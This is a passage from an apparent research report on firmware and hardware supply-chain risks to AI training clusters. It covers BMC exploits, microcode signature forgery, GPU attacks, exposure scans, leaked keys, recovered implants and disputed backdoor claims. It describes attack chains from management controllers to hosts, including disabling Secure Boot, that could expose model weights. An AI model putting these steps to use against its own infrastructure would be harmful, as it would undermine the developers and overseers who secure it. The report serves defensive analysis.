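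Some of the flaws exposed passwords. The BMC took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were correct, which let the team work out valid names. The team then used an old weakness in the management protocol to obtain a hash of the password and guess the password offline. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to their decryption keys. Another flaw, in the login code, let an attacker run code without logging in. It was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked the protections against memory attacks that ordinary computers have long had.

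The team then moved from the BMC to the host. It used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change how the host started and get a command line without a password. It also used the BMC to write to the chip that holds the host's startup settings, and turned off Secure Boot, the feature that stops a computer from starting unsigned software. The host's disk was not encrypted. These steps matter more to an AI developer than the count of 18, because someone with full control of the host can usually read any model weights stored on it or passing through it. AMI patched the flaws after NVIDIA reported them.

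A later flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker skip the login. Eclypsium, another firmware security company, used it to create an administrator account. Its *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* traces the flaw to an exception that can allow requests from the BMC's own host without a password. The BMC identified where a request came from using an address in the request itself, which the sender could forge.

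Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, a server sold for AI training, and in an emulator for an Asus server. For an ASRock Rack device, Eclypsium relied on reading the code. SecurityWeek also lists Lenovo as an affected maker. NVIDIA is on AMI's customer list, but its servers didn't necessarily have this flaw, because each maker adapts the firmware and uses a different version.

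Shared firmware also slows repairs. AMI sends its patch to the server makers, each maker builds it into its own update, and the customer then has to take servers out of service to install it. The flaw closely resembled one that AMI had patched in 2023, and Eclypsium could not tell whether the earlier fix had been incomplete or a separate change had caused the new problem.

Eclypsium began its earlier work on MegaRAC after learning in August 2022 that AMI source code had leaked online. The leak was linked to a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, one of AMI's partners. Eclypsium looked for flaws partly because criminals might already have been reading the same files.

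### Moore's survey of 40 vendors

The Supermicro and AMI studies each covered one firmware family in depth. Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and reported 123 confirmed findings across 31 of them. He rated nine as critical, 14 as high, and the other 100 as medium, low or informational. By August 2026 he had drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* described the flaws as largely unpatched at the time.

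Moore's project relied heavily on language models, using 38 billion tokens in one month. About half went to measuring how common the problems were, 14% to reproducing and emulating flaws, 6% to exploit development, and 5% to unpacking and analysing firmware. Moore also gave eight models the same HPE firmware, with 12 known points to find. All eight found the same six points, but two other points each appeared in only one model's report. Some reports overstated a problem or described a safety check that wasn't in the code. Moore advises running several models on the same file, counting how often they agree, and rating severity by hand.

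Each suspected flaw went through repeated attempts to refute it, and most were ruled out. Moore counted 620 raw leads at one stage, of which 210 were dropped early because they were already known or had a ready explanation, such as a default password. He also recorded 396 failed experiments. His team tested the remaining leads in emulation, and some of them on real machines.

These physical tests covered nine servers from two makers. Together with the emulators, they produced 15 proofs that code had run, so many of the 123 findings must be based on partial tests or on reading decompiled code (machine code translated back into readable form). Such evidence can be strong for a simple flaw, such as a password built into the firmware, but it is weaker for an attack that depends on exact conditions in memory. Moore's company sells tools for finding exposed devices, which gives it an interest in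 the subject, though the vendors can check its claims against their own code.

Network World reports that Supermicro had added a fixed password to stop its baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from leaking password hashes, but the fixed password itself gave attackers a way in. Another product accepted unsigned configuration backups, so an attacker could plant a file that the BMC ran at every start. The attacker's access survived a reset and required no change to the firmware or its signature check.

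Attackers could exploit another group of flaws through the hardware supply chain. The BMC requests descriptions from other components, including GPUs, network cards and power supplies, over an internal connection. Moore found that the code reading these descriptions used the lengths stated in them without checking them, and that nothing verified which component had sent them. A counterfeit or second-hand part could therefore attack the BMC from inside the case, without a password or a network connection.

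Most of the findings require a valid login. Moore reports four chains of flaws, on three vendors' software, that give an attacker administrator control of the BMC without a login. He says getting from there into the firmware is harder, and reaching the host is harder still. Network World gives a more alarming account, in which several bugs let an attacker with no login run code on the host.

The software with the widest reach is OpenBMC, an open-source project that Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies use in some of their machines. In September 2026, todb (2026), writing for runZero, disclosed that OpenBMC had a login bypass and flaws that let a user gain extra rights. TechSpot lists NVIDIA's version of OpenBMC among the products affected by the login flaws, but says an attacker would have to combine the login flaws with others to take full control.

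### Processors, GPUs and network cards

Thompson suggested in 1984 that someone could hide a backdoor as deep as a processor's microcode, the built-in code that controls how it carries out instructions. Google researchers have since shown that they could load their own microcode into AMD processors. AMD issues microcode updates to fix faults, and the processor checks each update's signature before accepting it. The check relies on a fingerprint of the update file, so it is secure only if nobody can make a second file with the same fingerprint.

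Google, quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), explained that AMD had used the wrong kind of function to make the fingerprint. The function, CMAC, is meant for two parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different file with the same fingerprint, and AMD's processors had to contain the key to do the check. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' discovery that the key in an old AMD chip was an example printed in a NIST publication.

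The attack, which Google named EntrySign, lets its user change what the processor's instructions do. *EntrySign* (spq, 2025), a talk by one of the Google engineers, reports that it works on AMD's Zen to Zen 5 processors. These generations include server chips. *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda) describes tools that independent researchers built on the same flaw, using processors that still lack the patch. A complete fix requires a firmware update from each server maker, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

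The attacker first needs administrator rights on the machine, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161*, so the attack mainly concerns customers who rent a server and don't trust its owner. Microcode updates disappear when the processor loses power, so a lasting attack would need something else, such as altered firmware, to load the malicious microcode at every start.

There is less public evidence about GPU firmware. *FAARM* (2025) proposes a defence against MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. These GPUs loaded their firmware without checking a signature, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could replace it, then read data from protected memory or silently change an AI model's outputs. MOLE shows that malicious GPU firmware can seriously harm an AI workload, but Mali GPUs are not used to train large models.

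NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a defence that Mali lacked. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a chain in which each component checks the signature on the next one's firmware before the next one starts. Parts of the sequence are hidden inside the chip, so the paper reconstructs them from driver code and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. None of the attacks described in this section got past that chain. This is weak evidence that it's sound, because outsiders can't inspect all of it, and Supermicro's check also looked sound until somebody studied the table. Signed firmware also has a known physical weakness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes disturbing a chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature.

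The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that takes over a whole computer through its GPU without changing the firmware. The attack flips bits in the GPU's memory to corrupt the records of which program may use which part of that memory, then exploits flaws in the GPU's driver. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) identifies the memory as GDDR6. The largest training accelerators use another type, so the attack may not work on them.

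For network cards, the closest public test is Moore's work on BlueField-3, an NVIDIA card with its own processors and its own BMC. It was one of seven platforms on which he tried to get from a first connection to control of the host. He tested the card's management software, so his work doesn't show whether someone could corrupt the firmware that handles network traffic.

### What an attacker needs first

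The attacks start from very different positions.

| Part tested | Result | What the attacker needs first | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro BMC, signature check | Altered firmware installed | Administrator rights on the BMC or host, or an administrator who installs the file | Emulator and physical board |
| AMI BMC, login | New administrator account | A network connection to the BMC, or access from its host | Physical HPE server, emulators |
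| AMI BMC, route to the host | Command line on the host, Secure Boot turned off | Control of the BMC | NVIDIA's laboratory |
| BMCs in Moore's survey | Administrator control in the worst cases | Usually a login; none for four chains | Code analysis, emulators, nine physical servers |
| AMD processor | Researchers' own microcode loaded | Administrator rights on the host | Zen to Zen 5 processors |
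| Arm Mali GPU | Protected data read, AI outputs changed | Control of the operating system | Mali GPU |
| GPU memory (GPUBreach) | Control of the whole computer | Ability to run a program on the GPU | GPU with GDDR6 memory |

An attacker can combine flaws to meet these conditions. A login bypass gives the attacker the administrator rights needed to install a forged firmware image, and the image preserves the attacker's access after the owner fixes the login flaw. Supermicro (2024) disclosed a critical flaw in its BMCs' web server, which Tereshkin also found and Moore lists as exploitable before login. An attacker with network access might have been able to combine it with the signature flaw to install a permanent implant, although the published work on the two flaws doesn't include such a test.

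The operator's network setup determines whether an attacker can reach the BMC. NVIDIA advises putting BMCs on a separate management network, which would block most of the remote attacks in the table until an intruder got inside that network. But The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that some GPU providers had left BMCs open to the internet.

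Researchers also work under easier conditions than intruders. They own the machine, choose its firmware version, attach debugging cables and start again after a crash. Someone attacking a guarded data centre may get only a few attempts before a failed update or an unexpected restart draws attention. Researchers did not break into a working training cluster or copy a developer's model weights in any of these tests. They showed that individual steps of such a theft are possible, but a thief would still have to find the right servers and send out terabytes of data unnoticed.

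Published research can also understate what attackers are able to do. Companies and universities report flaws so that vendors can fix them, but a state that finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Moore's project suggests that flaws are becoming easier to find, since he covered 40 vendors within weeks with the help of AI models that anyone can rent.

Attackers have used at least one of these laboratory findings. Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the AMI login bypass when it published the flaw. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, the first BMC flaw on the list. The catalogue doesn't record how many servers were attacked or whether any belonged to an AI company.

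## Measurements of exposure and frequency

A laboratory attack shows that a method works on one kind of machine, but not how many such machines an attacker can reach. Researchers have tried to estimate this by counting exposed BMCs, leaked signing keys and breaches that began at a supplier. The totals are often large and depend heavily on what each researcher chose to include.

### Management controllers on the public internet

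Alongside his firmware research, Moore measured how many BMCs anyone on the internet could contact. He began with Shodan, a search engine that records which devices answer at public internet addresses. He ran 79 searches, each written for one family of devices, using details such as the title of HPE's login page or the wording of Dell's certificates. Searching by port number (the numbered channel on which a service listens) would have returned mostly irrelevant machines. One port gave 10,400 results, and only 511 remained when he added the product's name. The merged results contained 170,869 addresses.

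Moore's scanner then tried 63 ports at each address, and 126,151 hosts answered. Many were decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. The scanner applied nine tests for decoys, including a certificate that contained the word "honeypot", signs of two different makers' BMCs at one address, and answers on 12 or more ports. Moore chose 12 because a limit of 10 also excluded real BMCs. The tests identified 27,796 hosts, or 22%, as decoys. Moore counted another 83,659 as BMCs, a figure that would include any decoys the tests missed.

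Of the hosts that answered, 40,634 responded to IPMI, the old management protocol from which NVIDIA's team had obtained password hashes. The scanner got a hash from 24,129 of them (59.4%) without logging in. The protocol's specification requires the BMC to send this hash during a login. The hash is computed from the account's password and several values the caller can already see, such as the username and two random numbers. The caller can then try passwords on their own computer until one produces the same hash. These guesses never reach the BMC, so it can't lock the account in response. Patching the weakness would mean departing from the specification, but operators can turn IPMI off where the product allows it.

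An attacker with a hash still has to guess the password. HPE gave many of its older servers a factory password of eight digits, and one GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Moore found 694 HPE servers, at 84 organisations, still using their factory password, though only six of these servers were on the public internet. HPE gave other servers an eight-character password drawn from a set of 34 characters, which allows 1.8 trillion possibilities. Moore did not search that range, so his count probably misses some servers that still use their factory password.

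Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that a separate scan by researchers at Lava found 36,872 controllers, of which 24,650 gave out password material before login, within about 2% of Moore's figure. Lava also used Shodan, so both scans would miss whatever Shodan misses. Moore's percentage is less stable than his count. Another table in his slides lists 50,945 internet hosts answering IPMI and 23,288 (46%) giving out a hash.

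Bonkoski and Halderman (2013), in *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*, used a different method. On 7 May 2013 they scanned every public address, downloaded the certificates of the web servers they found, and counted over 100,000 devices with the default certificates of Supermicro, Dell or HP. Dominach (2013), in *University of Michigan Team Publishes Paper on BMC/IPMI Security Issues*, puts the number at more than 105,000. The method missed other makers' products and any device whose owner had replaced the default certificate. In the same year, Moore counted around 300,000 servers at serious risk, according to Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online*. Because two counts from the same year differ this much, the drop from over 100,000 in 2013 to 83,659 in 2026 is poor evidence that exposure has fallen.

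Moore summarises the 2013 census as finding roughly 40% of the devices vulnerable, but that figure and his own 59.4% refer to different weaknesses. The Michigan researchers had studied Supermicro's firmware, where an overlong username or password at the web login could give an attacker full control, and judged 30 of 64 images vulnerable. Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted over 35,000 exposed Supermicro controllers that year, so the 40% probably reflects Supermicro's share of the exposed devices.

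### The same checks inside corporate networks

Moore also ran his checks on 130,448 devices from an anonymised sample of corporate networks. The table compares these devices with the internet hosts, using his second count, which differs slightly from the first.

| | Public internet | Corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Give out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
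| Exploitable without a login through weaknesses already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Exploitable without a login once Moore's new findings are added | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Known weaknesses were about four times as common inside companies as on the internet, while the new findings added 21 percentage points in both places. Moore points to survivor bias as the reason for the difference. Criminals have presumably already attacked many of the easiest internet targets, whose owners then repaired or disconnected them, so the machines still online look more secure than average. The equal rise from the new findings fits this explanation, because nobody could have removed machines over flaws that were still unknown. Decoys also lower the internet percentages, but excluding them would raise the 2.0% figure only to about 2.5%.

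The corporate sample is the better guide to an AI cluster, since an internet scan can't detect BMCs on a separate management network. Its results are not reassuring, because old weaknesses seem to last longer where outsiders can't reach them, and an attacker who arrives through a supplier's technician or a malicious update may already be inside. But the sample is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether it includes any AI developers.

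Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, says Lava's total covers enterprise, cloud and AI data centres, but it is difficult to find out what a particular exposed server does. Moore combined his scans with billions of Shodan records but could match only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers, about 3%, to the servers they manage.

### Leaked and shared signing keys

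An attacker who has a supplier's private key can get past the signature check without finding a flaw in it. Binarly has searched its collection of firmware for keys that makers should never have shipped. The largest case involves the Platform Key, the Secure Boot master key that controls the lists of software a computer may start. AMI gave its customers test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", probably expecting each maker to substitute its own. Many products went on sale with the test key still in place. Binarly's *PKfail* traces one private key to a public GitHub repository, in a file protected by a four-character password.

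Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. More than 10% contained an untrusted Platform Key, as did 8% of those from the last four years. The affected images belonged to almost 900 devices. Binarly found 22 such keys but describes finding the private half of only one, so an outsider with that leaked key could exploit fewer than 10% of the images. The percentages count firmware releases, not machines in use, so a product with ten releases counts ten times, regardless of how many units were sold.

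Binarly also opened a website where anyone could submit firmware for checking. Slides from a conference talk, *PKfail* (2024), report four more keys among the submissions, one of them from Supermicro, and 61 firmware images with test keys from Insyde, another firmware supplier. People chose what to submit, so these results reveal new cases but can't be used to estimate a rate.

*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counts leaks of a second kind of key, which Intel's Boot Guard uses to check a computer's firmware before the firmware runs. A repository that appeared on GitHub in 2022 held five Boot Guard keys and one other key, which together affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2023, a ransomware gang published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four Boot Guard keys used in 116 devices and 27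 other signing keys used in 57 products. In 2025, Binarly found two keys inside an update package for devices made by Clevo, and then found firmware for Gigabyte devices that used the same keys, so a leak at one company can expose another company's customers.

These leaks affect fewer products than the Secure Boot test keys, but they are harder to repair. For Secure Boot, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, points owners to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the Platform Key. With Boot Guard, the maker permanently burns a fingerprint of the key information into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked keys in firmware released in 2025.

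Matrosov and Pagani also report that on some Supermicro servers, the key that signs the BMC's bootloader is labelled as a test key not to be trusted. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guarded the key as carefully as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key had not leaked but doubt that it was guarded as carefully. When they checked again in 2025, Supermicro's latest firmware for those servers still used the test key.

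A problem can be common in firmware scans without being dangerous. Over 67% of 21,610 images with a certain Intel component contained an expired certificate, which Matrosov and Pagani consider harmless in itself.

### How long repairs take

When Binarly repeated its Platform Key scan about eight months after disclosing the problem, the number of affected devices had dropped sharply. None of the devices released so far in 2025 had an untrusted key, so makers had evidently changed what they shipped. The scan doesn't show how many customers had installed new firmware on machines they already owned.

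The best figures on patch installation cover software in general. SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, states that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, which presumably covers only completed fixes, since most of the flaws were not fully fixed. BMC firmware probably takes longer, because each patch has to pass through the server maker first.

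The evidence on how much longer is limited. *Over 20 thousand servers have their iLO interfaces exposed to the internet* (Kopriva, 2022) found many of those HPE controllers running outdated firmware with known flaws. Of Moore's 694 HPE servers with factory passwords, 269 ran the last version that HPE released for that generation of controller. Owners who never changed the password are probably also worse than average at updating, so the figure can't be generalized to all servers. The 269 also had a serious weakness that no update would fix.

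Delays can start before a patch reaches the customer. Secure Boot uses a list of signed programs to reject, and Matrosov and Pagani compared Microsoft's copy with the one from the UEFI Forum, the industry body for UEFI firmware. The Forum's copy lacked some entries for more than six months, which left any manufacturer relying on it open to a publicly known attack.

Suppliers are also slow to fix security problems in their own accounts. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports, based on Verizon's data, that only 23% of third-party organisations completely fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) on their cloud accounts. They took nearly eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

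### Why counts of supplier breaches disagree

According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 48% of the breaches in its 2025 data involved a third party. The share was 30% in the previous edition, double the 15% in the edition before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

Verizon's definition of a third-party breach covers much more than attacks on suppliers. TechTarget and SOCRadar describe three kinds of case, which can overlap: an attacker enters through a vendor's software, breaks into a vendor that hosts the victim's data, or uses a vendor's connection to the victim's systems. The software cases include ordinary flaws in a vendor's product. If a criminal exploits a flaw in a firewall that a company failed to patch, the breach can count as third-party even though nobody broke into the firewall's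 maker.

In the same two editions, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw also rose, from 20% to 31%. If Verizon counted all of those breaches as third-party cases, they could account for 11 of the 18 points by which the third-party share rose. The remaining increase would still be considerable, but far smaller than the reported 60%.

Verizon's sample covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, but it isn't random. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) explains that the data come from outside contributors, so a change in who contributes can change the result. The third-party share of breaches also doesn't measure a company's chance of being breached. The share would rise if attacks through suppliers stayed constant while other attacks became rarer. It therefore can't be used as p, the yearly chance that a given supplier is compromised,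 in the calculation of risk across many suppliers.

Other collections list individual supply chain attacks, including those compiled by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application connected to the business software Salesforce, and used them to take data from dozens of its customers. A list of attacks would count this campaign once, not once per victim. Collections of malicious software packages count uploaded files, so an attacker who publishes the same code under 100 names adds 100 to the total, even if nobody installs any of them.

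All these totals leave out attacks that nobody has discovered or made public. The gap is probably widest for state attackers, since RAND's interviewees said that these attackers' most serious operations mostly stay secret. Victims also have little reason to investigate a poisoned update if its signature is genuine.

No public count covers AI developers alone. Verizon's overall third-party share is a poor substitute because the share varies widely by industry. SOCRadar gives 61% for manufacturing and 32% for healthcare. Leading AI developers buy unusual hardware, depend on a few large cloud companies and attract capable spies, so their share could lie well outside that range.

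## Hardware implants and hidden controls: what is confirmed and what is disputed

As of early December 2026, no public report has confirmed a hardware or firmware implant in an AI training cluster. An implant is a malicious component or piece of code hidden in a machine. Investigators have recovered a few implants from other computers, and leaked documents describe many more. The evidence is much weaker for the best-known story of spy chips on server boards, and weaker still for China's claim that one of NVIDIA's AI chips has a backdoor.

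### Two implants that investigators recovered

In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, announced that it had found an implant, which it named iLOBleed, in iLO, the BMC in HPE's servers. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an unknown attacker hid inside the controller. The implant was disguised as a module of the controller's own firmware and gave full control of the server, but the attacker seems to have used it only to erase disks. The attacker set it to repeat the erasure at intervals, so a server would lose its data again even after its owner reinstalled the operating system.

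iLOBleed survived reinstallation and faked firmware updates, as Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes, but the attackers made one visible mistake. HPE had redesigned the controller's web page in later versions, so an infected controller displayed a new version number on an old-looking page.

Nobody has established how the attackers got in. HPE (2022) linked the implant to a flaw it had fixed in 2017 in iLO 4, an older generation of the controller. The Record mentions two theories, neither of which would require a corrupt supplier: the attackers exploited old iLO firmware, or they took over the server first and moved from there into the controller.

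Amnpardaz had the malicious code itself, which is better evidence than documents or anonymous testimony. But the code doesn't show how widely it was used, and according to SecurityWeek, the company said only that the victims were organisations in Iran. Amnpardaz was puzzled that an attacker able to afford such a tool would use it to erase disks, which was likely to get it noticed.

*Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes an older and more elaborate case. Kaspersky used the name Equation Group for a spying operation whose tools could rewrite the firmware of hard disks. A disk has its own small processor, and its firmware controls what the computer receives when it reads from the disk. Kaspersky recovered two modules for rewriting this firmware. One of them worked on more than a dozen brands, including Seagate and Western Digital, according to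 Securelist, the company's research site.

The group started with ordinary malware on a running computer. *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, explains that the attackers first used a small program to check that they had reached the right target, and only then installed their larger tools. Once they had altered the disk's firmware, formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system didn't remove the alteration. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told Threatpost that he had never seen malware so resistant to removal. Antivirus software couldn't reliably check the firmware, because any request to read or replace it went through the firmware itself. Kaspersky considered it easier and cheaper to throw away a suspect disk. The company found the firmware module on very few victims' machines and thought the group had probably used it only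 a few times.

The range of brands raised the question of whether the disk makers had helped. EFF, an American digital-rights group, could not reliably conclude either way. The makers' help may not have been necessary, since Jonas Zaddach and colleagues had already altered the firmware of a commercial disk using only public information and reverse engineering (*Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, 2013).

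### The AMI flaw, exploited by someone

Almost the only evidence that attackers have used the login bypass in AMI's BMC firmware is an official statement. CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 June 2025, citing "evidence of active exploitation". The alert names no victim, attacker or malware. A copy of the entry published by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, gives a repair deadline of 16 July 2025 and marks the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown".

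CISA adds flaws to the catalogue for attempted as well as successful attacks, including attempts against decoys. The entry is therefore good evidence that somebody tried the exploit outside a laboratory, but it doesn't establish that the attacker took over a working server or left an implant in one. Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw on a server sold for AI training, so an attack on an AI company is possible, but there is no published evidence of one.

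Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, but Amnpardaz had described real attacks on HPE's controllers more than three years earlier. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that attackers have not exploited it.

### What the NSA papers show about interception

The best public evidence that a state has tampered with equipment on its way to a customer comes from leaked documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA article from June 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide* (2014), which draws on documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden. According to the article, NSA staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers bound for targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants that would later contact the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it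 on. The article says that one beacon made contact after several months and gave the agency a way into the network. Photographs show staff opening a box marked with the logo of Cisco, the American network equipment maker.

A catalogue of NSA tools that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 gives more technical detail. One tool, DEITYBOUNCE, altered the startup firmware of Dell servers. Another, IRONCHEF, combined altered firmware in HP servers with an added component that communicated by radio. A radio link could carry stolen data out of a machine that had no internet connection, but it would be far too slow for terabytes of model weights.

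The catalogue also lists IRATEMONK, a tool for altering the firmware of hard disks from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung. The description closely matches what Kaspersky found in 2015. Kaspersky did not name the NSA as the Equation Group, but the match is one reason many researchers do. Outside laboratories have also examined code that does what this page describes, so the leaker's word is not the only evidence for the catalogue. Kaspersky also reported that scientists who had attended a conference in Houston later received a disc of conference material by post, which installed the Equation Group's malware and may have been intercepted on the way.

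Together these sources make it very likely that the NSA regularly intercepted equipment around 2010. They don't show how many machines it altered or whether it still uses the method. They also don't show that Cisco, Dell or HP cooperated. If they had, interception would have been a roundabout method, and Cisco's chief executive complained about it to President Obama in 2014. Nobody has published an examination of an intercepted server with the implant still inside, so the catalogue's claims about server hardware still rest on the agency's own account.

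Intercepting a delivery suits an attacker with one particular target, because the attacker already knows the customer and can alter a single server. A buyer who tests only a sample of each shipment would probably miss that server. An attacker who alters boards at a factory has to guess where they will go, or alter many and risk discovery.

### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

In *The Big Hack*, published by *Bloomberg Businessweek* in October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards at factories in China. They wrote that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. According to the article, the chips were connected to the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to manage a server remotely. When the server started, the chips could change its instructions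 so that it fetched and accepted more code from the attackers' computers. Robertson and Riley cited 17 people, nearly all anonymous, as confirming the tampering or other parts of the story.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report of malicious chips in Supermicro server boards in unusual detail. Amazon said it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in the Supermicro boards in its systems. Apple said it had found no planted chips and suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and judged the infection accidental. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro later hired an investigations firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

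Bloomberg stood by its reporting and extended it in February 2021 with a second article, *The Long Hack*, which drew on interviews with more than 50 people. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found servers sending data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips, and that in 2014 attackers had entered Intel's network through malware from Supermicro's update site. It also quoted a named former security executive who said officials had warned him in a briefing about an added chip, though he did not claim to have examined one. Supermicro called the article a mixture of "disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said that no government agency had contacted it about the investigations described.

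Such a chip is technically possible. In a conference talk in December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that sat between a Supermicro BMC and its flash chip and changed the firmware as the BMC read it. His experiment rebuts the objection that such a small component could not do anything useful, but it is not evidence that China installed one.

The main reason for doubt is that, eight years after the 2018 report, nobody has publicly produced an altered board, a photograph of a chip taken from a victim's server, or an independent laboratory report. If the report was right, the altered boards reached dozens of companies, and any of them could have kept a board, X-rayed it and published the result. Classified evidence might explain officials' silence, but it explains less well why two large public companies issued such unequivocal denials. The claims about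 startup code and the update site are more plausible technically, because attackers have used altered firmware and malicious updates elsewhere, but the public evidence for them is also mostly testimony.

### China's allegations about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gives two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement includes no technical analysis of an H20. The regulator required NVIDIA to submit an explanation and supporting material, which is not a penalty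 under Chinese law.

A social media account linked to Chinese state television claimed that hardware backdoors in NVIDIA's H20 chips could allow remote shutdown, according to dientuungdung.vn's Vietnamese report *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

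NVIDIA may know how to build a remote shutdown feature without having put one in the H20. The regulator also had political and commercial reasons to press the company. The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, and some Chinese companies had dropped the American memory maker Micron after it failed a security review in 2023, according to Geopolitechs. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in denying the claim. No chip containing the feature has been publicly produced, and nobody outside the company can fully verify the denial because outsiders can't inspect everything inside its chips.

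### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The American proposal that worried the Chinese regulator is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to stop AI chip smuggling. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

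The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The text does not specify a method. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, lists inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chip itself, which would be the hardest to evade.

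Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to reply. The chip proves its identity cryptographically in the reply, using the same ability that supports attestation. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia, a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, because a reply from there, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

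A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. The check also depends on the chip's identity key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine in the right country.

### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators, later named Fleet Intelligence, that can help with location checks. The customer installs a program called an agent on its GPU servers. NVIDIA says the agent sends data on the machines' health and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, the service also checks signed measurements of the GPU's firmware against the expected values. The agent's source code is public, and NVIDIA says the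 agent can't change the machine's settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* adds that NVIDIA could not use the software to switch off chips that it found in China.

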